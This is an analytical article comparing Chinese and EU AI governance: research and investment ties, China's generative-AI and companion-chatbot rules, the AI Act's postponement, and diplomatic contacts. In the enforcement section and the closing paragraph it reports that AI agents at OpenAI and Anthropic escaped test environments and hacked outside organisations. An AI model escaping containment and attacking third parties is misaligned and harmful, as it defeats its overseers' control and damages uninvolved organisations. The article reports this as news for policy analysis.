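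The objection applies far more strongly to cooperation than to mutual learning. A European official can study the algorithm registry without trusting the people who run it, but a European laboratory that shares a facial recognition method has to consider where that method will end up.

### Research and investment ties

European laboratories were already doing a lot of AI research with Chinese ones. In its November 2023 report *AI entanglements*, MERICS counted 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author at an institution in China or Hong Kong and one in Europe. These papers grew from about 5% of Europe's AI output in 2017 to about 10% in 2021, and from 6% to 8% of China's English-language output.

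"Europe" here includes Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as well as the EU. British institutions produced only about a sixth of Europe's AI research but took part in about 47% of the joint papers. German institutions came next, taking part in about 12%. The totals therefore overstate how closely the EU itself was tied to China.

About 44% of the papers (16,386) had Chinese partners that included institutions the military controlled or had close ties to. MERICS warns that these links do not all carry the same risk, since many such universities also work on medical or environmental AI. But some of the cases it describes are hard to defend. In 2022, for example, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich and colleagues at a Chinese military university co-wrote a paper on extracting data from remote-sensing images, a step towards automated targeting.

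Investment was small by comparison. MERICS used Crunchbase, a company database, to count the funding deals for AI companies from 2017 to 2022 that included investors from the other side.

| | Chinese investors in European AI companies | European investors in Chinese AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | 98 | 81 |
| Share of all AI deals in the receiving market | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Total raised in those deals | €1.4 billion | €11.2 billion |

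The totals include money from every investor in a deal, so they do not show how much moved between Europe and China. MERICS also thinks it undercounted Chinese investment, because some Chinese-controlled funds have their headquarters elsewhere.

MERICS recommends "recalibrating" these ties instead of cutting them. It says researchers should check who their partners are and what the work could be used for, and governments should give them the information to do so and intervene where the risks are prohibitive. Export controls alone would not address much of the problem, since the EU exempts basic research and its AI-related controls mostly cover hardware. Withdrawing would also have drawbacks, since China leads in fields such as computer vision, and Siemens, which has an AI laboratory in Beijing, does research on safe and responsible AI with Chinese partners.

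### How later scholars used the article

Hine and Floridi, among the first to discuss the article in print, cite the 2021 version as the existing comparison of China and the EU, and set out to provide the missing comparison of China and the United States. They keep the idea of a "Good AI Society" and the commitment to ethical pluralism, and add historical explanations and a statistical analysis of the documents' vocabulary. Like Roberts and colleagues, they conclude that there is room for "dialogue and mutual growth" despite serious obstacles to cooperation.

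*Diplomatic relationship-building in the age of generative AI* (Xia, 2024) cites the published article for the point that scholars had rarely compared the aims and outcomes of Chinese and European AI policy. Xia goes well beyond mutual learning and argues that the two sides might agree on at least a minimal framework for generative AI (systems that create text, images and other content), because neither wants to depend on American technology and both fear disinformation. AI translation might also help. Diplomats told Xia that interpretation often leaves only 45 minutes of effective discussion in a three-hour meeting between the two sides.

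The shared fear of disinformation is weaker common ground than it sounds because, by Xia's account, the EU worries about manipulated and polarised voters, while China worries about challenges to Party rule. A measure that reassured Chinese officials could look like censorship to the EU. Faster translation would not remove that disagreement. ANSA (2023) reported that at an official digital dialogue in September 2023, the European Commission's vice-president Věra Jourová called for engaging China in global AI governance and also raised a UN report on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang.

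Four of the seven authors later examined the barriers to international AI governance, and possible ways forward, in *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024). Gómez-Hernández and García García doubt that China and the EU are moving closer. In *Anti-scale regulations*, they note that the two sides had once laid foundations for cooperation on AI, but argue that the bilateral disagreement has since become a contest over international forums and coalitions.

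## What China and the EU did next, 2023 to December 2026

Roberts and colleagues last revised their article in September 2022, eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. China's algorithm rules and the draft AI Act mostly dealt with systems built for a particular purpose, and neither was well suited to a program that can write and converse on almost any subject, so both governments had to write new rules. Because these rules came after the article, they are a useful test of its claim that China puts innovation first and the EU puts rights first.

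### China's rules and the AI Plus initiative

In July 2023 the CAC and six other Chinese agencies issued interim measures on generative AI, effective 15 August. According to a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures cover almost any service that generates content for the public in China, including services run from abroad, and set rules for training data, content moderation and complaints. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", prevent output that incites subversion or harms national unity, guard against discrimination and respect privacy.

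The agencies had softened the text since their April draft. They dropped a demand that generated content be true and accurate, and asked instead for effective measures to improve accuracy. They also exempted research and internal use. The final text protects the state and social order most firmly, but the changes mainly helped industry.

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, do more for users. Companies must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated material that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users about suspected synthetic content. The labels help people avoid deception and help the authorities trace content to its source. A similar EU duty to mark synthetic content took effect eleven months later.

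The best evidence that China still puts innovation first is "AI Plus", an initiative the State Council launched in August 2025 to spread AI through research, industry, consumption, public services and government. Its targets are for the use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank with support from Amazon, Microsoft and others, describes Chinese policy as consistent since the AIDP, though its focus is widening from developing AI to spreading it through the economy.

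The initiative also promoted "companion-type" applications, which regulators were about to restrict. 董 and 汪 (2026) point out in a Chinese law article, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, that the State Council called for faster development of these applications. The State Council had already asked for assistants capable of emotional interaction eight years earlier, in the AIDP.

On 27 December 2025, the CAC published draft rules for AI companions. It issued the final version with four other bodies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July, as Duball reported in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service bots, study aids or work assistants.

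The aims in the first article are the healthy development of these services, national security, the public interest, and the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. The full text, translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), also includes an article on support for industry, under which the government backs home-grown algorithms and chips and encourages companies to offer companion services for children and older people. The state-owned China Daily's *New rules on AI set to protect minors* (2026) likewise describes the aim as balancing innovation with safety and the public interest.

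Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) describes the draft rules as an attempt to rein in a fast-growing sector. The draft would have let companies offer minors emotional companionship with a guardian's consent. In the final text, regulators were stricter and banned virtual partners and virtual relatives for everyone under 18.

They loosened other parts of the draft. It had required a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide, whereas the final text requires the company to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft had also required separate consent before a company trained its models on users' conversations, but companies now need that consent only for sensitive personal information in them. The second change favours industry and somewhat weakens privacy, since much of what people tell an AI companion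 is personal without being legally "sensitive".

"Innovation first" therefore still describes China's economic policy better than its regulation. Regulators have added real protection for users since 2022, but they have never relaxed the controls on political content to help a company innovate. These rules have little to do with common prosperity, because they restrict how companies treat their users and do not address how the gains from AI are shared.

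### The AI Act as adopted and amended

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. The Parliament and the Council kept the Commission's four levels of risk and added duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Developers must document these models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

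Other changes strengthened the law's basis in fundamental rights. Public bodies and some companies must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they use it. People can complain to an authority, and they can demand an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. The maximum fine for breaking a ban rose to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, from the €30 million or 6% the Commission had proposed.

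The EU then postponed most of the high-risk duties, including the assessment of effects on rights. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in sensitive areas and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. Less than four weeks before the first of those dates, the Parliament and the Council signed the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which sets new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, education and policing, a delay of sixteen months.
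- 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, a delay of a year.

The delay also means that more high-risk systems can remain exempt from the new duties after those duties take effect. A company that puts a system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

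The EU cited competitiveness as a reason for the amendment but justified the delay itself on practical grounds. The European Commission began its November 2025 proposal with its programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens, and estimated total savings of €297–433 million. It then said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the law. In the final text, the Parliament and the Council said that starting on time without those standards and authorities would raise companies' costs too much. They mentioned competitiveness in a separate passage, on standards for companies that must comply with several product laws at once.

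The practical reason for the delay is credible, because a company cannot easily prove that it complies with an unfinished standard. Roberts and colleagues had warned in their EU–US study how much the law would depend on standards bodies. But the EU could have kept the date and enforced the law leniently at first. Instead it chose to spare companies the cost of complying, which left the public waiting longer for the law's protection.

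The Parliament and the Council also resisted some of the Commission's cuts. The Commission wanted to end registration for AI systems in high-risk areas that companies had judged not to be high-risk, but the lawmakers kept a simpler form of it. They also added two bans that the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Because they limit free expression and the freedom to run a business, the lawmakers explained why the limits are proportionate under the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Chinese companion rules contain no comparable justification for their much broader limits on speech.

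### The first enforcement cases

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on developers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale, and the Commission can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the law's first enforcement test.

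The Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, it has said only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It has also asked whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU.

The outcome is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that some lawyers doubt the law covers such incidents. The Commission could instead argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of models they also sell. If it loses that argument, the law will not cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

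These cases do not fit "rights first" well. The Commission's first concern under its new powers is whether companies can contain their models, which is a question of public safety and cybersecurity. Rights such as privacy are at stake only indirectly, through the organisations that the agents hacked.

### A teenager's companion chatbot

The table compares how the Chinese companion rules and the AI Act apply to a 15-year-old who spends every evening talking to a chatbot that plays a romantic partner. The account of the Chinese rules comes from City-Yuwa and Latham & Watkins, and the current text of the AI Act is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

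| | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual partner for a 15-year-old | Banned | Allowed, unless the system uses banned manipulation or exploits the user's age |
| Before launch | Safety assessment sent to the provincial internet regulator; app stores must check for it | No assessment specific to companions |
| Telling the user it is AI | Required, with further reminders if the user seems dependent | Required, unless obvious |
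| Long sessions | Reminder after every two hours of continuous use | No specific duty |
| Parents | Safety alerts, usage summaries and limits on spending; consent for users under 14 | No specific duty |
| User at risk of suicide | Company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | No specific duty |
| Highest fine | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), if the breach harms life or health | €35 million or 7% of turnover for a banned practice; €15 million or 3% for failing to disclose |

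In China the company could not offer this character. It would have to identify the user as a minor and switch the service to a "minor mode" with time limits. It might still offer a different character, such as a study partner who is also a friend, but it could not flatter the user into emotional dependence or make it hard to leave the conversation.

The character is legal in principle in the EU. The AI Act bans systems that manipulate people or exploit weaknesses due to their age, but only if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator could probably use the ban against a chatbot that pressed a teenager to hurt themselves. It would be harder to use against one that gradually replaced the teenager's friends. The Chinese rules address that kind of replacement directly.

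Companion chatbots are not on the EU's list of high-risk systems. A chatbot that judged the user's emotions from their voice or face would be on the list, but the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed until December 2027. The company that developed the underlying model has its own duties, but these concern the model's general risks rather than the risk to an individual teenager. EU data protection law gives some extra protection. A company that relies on consent to process a child's data needs a parent's agreement if the child is below the age limit, which each member state sets between 13 and 16.

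In this example, China's rules protect a teenager's health in far more detail than the EU's do, although China supposedly puts innovation first and the EU puts rights first. The EU's fines are larger, but Chinese regulators can also order a company to stop the service, which may worry it more than a $30,000 fine.

The two sets of rules also protect different things. The Chinese list of prohibited content begins with threats to national security, calls to overthrow the socialist system and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that challenge its own, and mentions encouragement of suicide only after these. A companion chatbot must therefore avoid discussing some parts of Chinese history with a teenager, as well as avoid harming them. The AI Act leaves a European teenager freer to talk to the chatbot about politics, and lets the family complain to an authority whose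 decisions the courts can review.

Dong (董) and Wang (汪) object that Chinese regulators identify vulnerable people by age alone, and propose also considering a user's mental condition. Under the current rules, a severely depressed adult gets help in an emergency but not the special safeguards for minors and older people. They also want clearer definitions, and separate duties for companies that provide a companion service directly and those that provide it indirectly.

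The EU could adopt China's two-hour reminder or its ban on fostering dependence without adopting any of its political controls. China could also adopt the EU's right to complain to an independent authority, but it would have to change how it is governed, not only its AI rules.

### Official contacts

Learning of this kind requires no negotiation, and China and the EU have negotiated little on AI. They discussed it in September 2023 at the High-Level Digital Dialogue, their main official forum for the subject, but do not appear to have agreed a joint text. There may have been a later session, but the official talks that drew attention in 2026 were about trade. In June the two sides agreed to set up a new mechanism for trade and investment consultations, with four working groups, according to *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions* (Ng, 2026). One of their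 main disagreements is over export controls, which affect AI through the trade in chips and chipmaking equipment.

The EU's Economic and Social Committee and its Chinese counterpart held a round table in Hangzhou in September 2026, with AI on the agenda. Both are advisory bodies, so neither could commit its government to anything. The Chinese state portal China.org.cn reports calls for closer cooperation on AI governance but mentions no agreed text (*China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung*, 2026).

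According to that account, Vasco De Mello, from the employers' group of the European committee, argued that no country can manage AI's risks alone because data crosses borders. Miao Wei, of China's top political advisory body, wanted the two sides to work together against cross-border crime involving AI. Denis Jeambrun, a French trade unionist, suggested cooperation on ageing populations and labour shortages. He also listed chip production as a possible field, which would be hard to reconcile with the dispute over export controls.

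Lu Yi, from the Chinese side, came closest to the idea of common prosperity. Lu said that technological progress benefits people widely but harms particular groups, and called for more redistribution and social insurance for workers who lose their jobs. European trade unions might agree, but AI regulators on either side have little power over taxes and welfare benefits.

China and the EU have signed the same texts at larger meetings, including the non-binding declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the non-binding statement from the 2025 summit in Paris.

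### Arguments for cooperation and for caution in 2026

Much of the public case for cooperation in 2026 came from Chinese state media. Beijing Review's *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026), adapted from a speech at a technology fair in Tianjin, starts from the lack of a single global framework for AI and concludes that the question is now where and how China and the EU should cooperate, not whether they should. But the lack of a framework could equally mean that governments disagree about what it should contain.

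Charles Michel, a former president of the European Council and now a professor at a business school in Shanghai, made a different argument for cooperation in China Daily's *Collaboration seen as key to shaping the future of AI* (2026). He said that China and Europe approach AI differently but both want technological capacity, competitiveness and a place in the future economy. This is true, and it supports the view that "innovation first" now describes part of the EU's strategy too. But it is a weak reason to cooperate, because two economies that want to lead in the same industry are also rivals.

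CERRE advises the EU not to copy either China, where it considers companies effectively subordinate to the state, or the United States. It recommends that the EU instead work with "middle powers" such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore on an alternative that combines moderate regulation with more competition among AI companies. These countries share more of the EU's priorities, so an agreement with them would probably be easier to reach, but it would not bind the Chinese companies whose models Europeans use.

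De Mello's argument about shared risks is the hardest to dismiss. The agents that escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked organisations outside the companies testing them, and an agent from a Chinese laboratory could do the same to a European hospital. China and the EU could agree to warn each other of such incidents without sharing technology or settling their differences over surveillance and censorship. Each would still have to trust the other to report its own failures and to use the reports it receives only for defence.
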